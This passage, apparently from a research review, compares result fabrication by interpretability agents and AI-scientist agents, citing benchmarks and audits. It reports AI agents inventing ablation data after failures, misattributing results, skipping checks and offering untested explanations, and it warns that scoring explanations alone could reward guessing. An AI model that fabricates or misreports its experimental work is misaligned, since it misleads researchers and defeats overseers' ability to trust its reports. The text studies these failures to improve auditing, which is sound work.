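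Misattribution, however, may be more common among interpretability agents than among AI-scientist agents. Patching every head in a network produces a long list of numbers with nearly identical labels, and an agent can easily copy the wrong one. The methods compared in a machine-learning paper are usually fewer than the heads in a network and have more distinctive names. No study has compared misattribution in the two settings.

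Quick experiments should reduce fabrication, because an agent that can easily repeat a crashed ablation has less reason to invent the result, but nobody has varied how long experiments take and measured how honestly agents report them. The papers in Into the Unknown took an average of more than 14 hours each to produce, while a test on a small transformer may take seconds. The nearest evidence is discouraging. In OverclaimBench, agents skipped files that they could have opened with a single command. Lee and colleagues also found no link between how long a given agent worked on a paper and how many integrity criteria the paper met. The association averaged −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.18).

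Re-runs that take little compute also help the auditor. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour to audit an agent's interpretability project, whereas repeating Epoch AI's test would take 3,000 GPU-hours per model. Developers could therefore check interpretability agents often enough to catch false claims during training, though the possibility of being checked doesn't by itself make an agent more honest.

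Planting circuits gives a benchmark known answers to check explanations against, but it also lets the benchmark score an explanation without the evidence for it. The problems in *Into the Unknown* have no known answers, so a judge has to look at the evidence. If developers trained an agent on scores for the explanation alone, it could become better at guessing mechanisms while the evidence it reported stayed the same or got worse.

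The two settings probably differ most in the pressure for a positive result. A paper generally needs a finding, and the goal in tasks like Epoch AI's is a score above a baseline. An interpretability agent can often report whatever it finds, since "this head has no effect on the task" is a useful answer. SciIntegrity-Bench compared prompts to measure a related pressure, to finish the task, and found that it mainly affected disclosure. But pressure for a positive result can't fully explain fabrication. About half the problems in Into the Unknown were exploratory, such as finding where a theory stops working, yet six of the nine agents failed the integrity check on every problem.

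These differences suggest that interpretability agents should produce fewer false reports than AI-scientist agents using the same model. But the AI-scientist figures aren't a reliable upper limit, because nobody knows how large the effects are, and misattribution could outweigh the others.

### One failure in two settings, or two failures

The best argument that interpretability agents and AI-scientist agents have the same fabrication problem is that they share much of the same software. Claude Code ran the experiments in MLR-Bench and also explained planted circuits for Khan and colleagues. The triggers look similar too. Both kinds of agent have invented data after a failure. Requests for more ablations led Jr. AI Scientist to invent some, and interpretability agents could easily get the same requests.

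Many projects also belong to both categories, interpretability research and AI-scientist work. Like an AI scientist, the agent behind the 20 agent-run projects in the MechEvalAgent audit planned its work, ran experiments on language models and wrote a full report. There is no obvious reason why such an agent's tendency to fabricate would change when its topic moved from, say, image classifiers to attention heads.

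The argument for a separate form starts from how easily an agent can guess a mechanism. An agent that says "this head carries the country's name to the last token" may well be right without having tested anything. Claude Code, for example, correctly described the overall task of several planted circuits without running a causal test. An invented accuracy for a new training method is unlikely to be right, and someone who runs the method will probably notice the error.

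A reader's expectations can help expose a fabricated result, but they can also make one look credible. One human reviewer in MLR-Bench suspected fabrication because random sampling should have scored close to 0.5 and the paper gave 0.65. An interpretability agent that invents an ablation will probably choose a result that fits its explanation, and if the explanation is right, the invented result will look plausible to the reader.

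This difference is only one of degree. AI-scientist agents also guess mechanisms. In SciIntegrity-Bench, Kimi found a sudden jump in flame speed measurements that violated a known physical law. It reported two "combustion regimes" and offered four physical explanations for them, without ever considering measurement error. Interpretability agents also can't guess every result. An agent may correctly guess that ablating a head lowers the probability of the right answer, but it is unlikely to guess that the probability falls by 0.021.

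The evidence suggests that fabrication by interpretability agents and by AI-scientist agents is more likely a single failure with similar causes than two separate ones. False claims can escape notice more easily in interpretability reports, because a correct explanation makes the evidence beside it look trustworthy. Auditors therefore have to check expected results as carefully as surprising ones.
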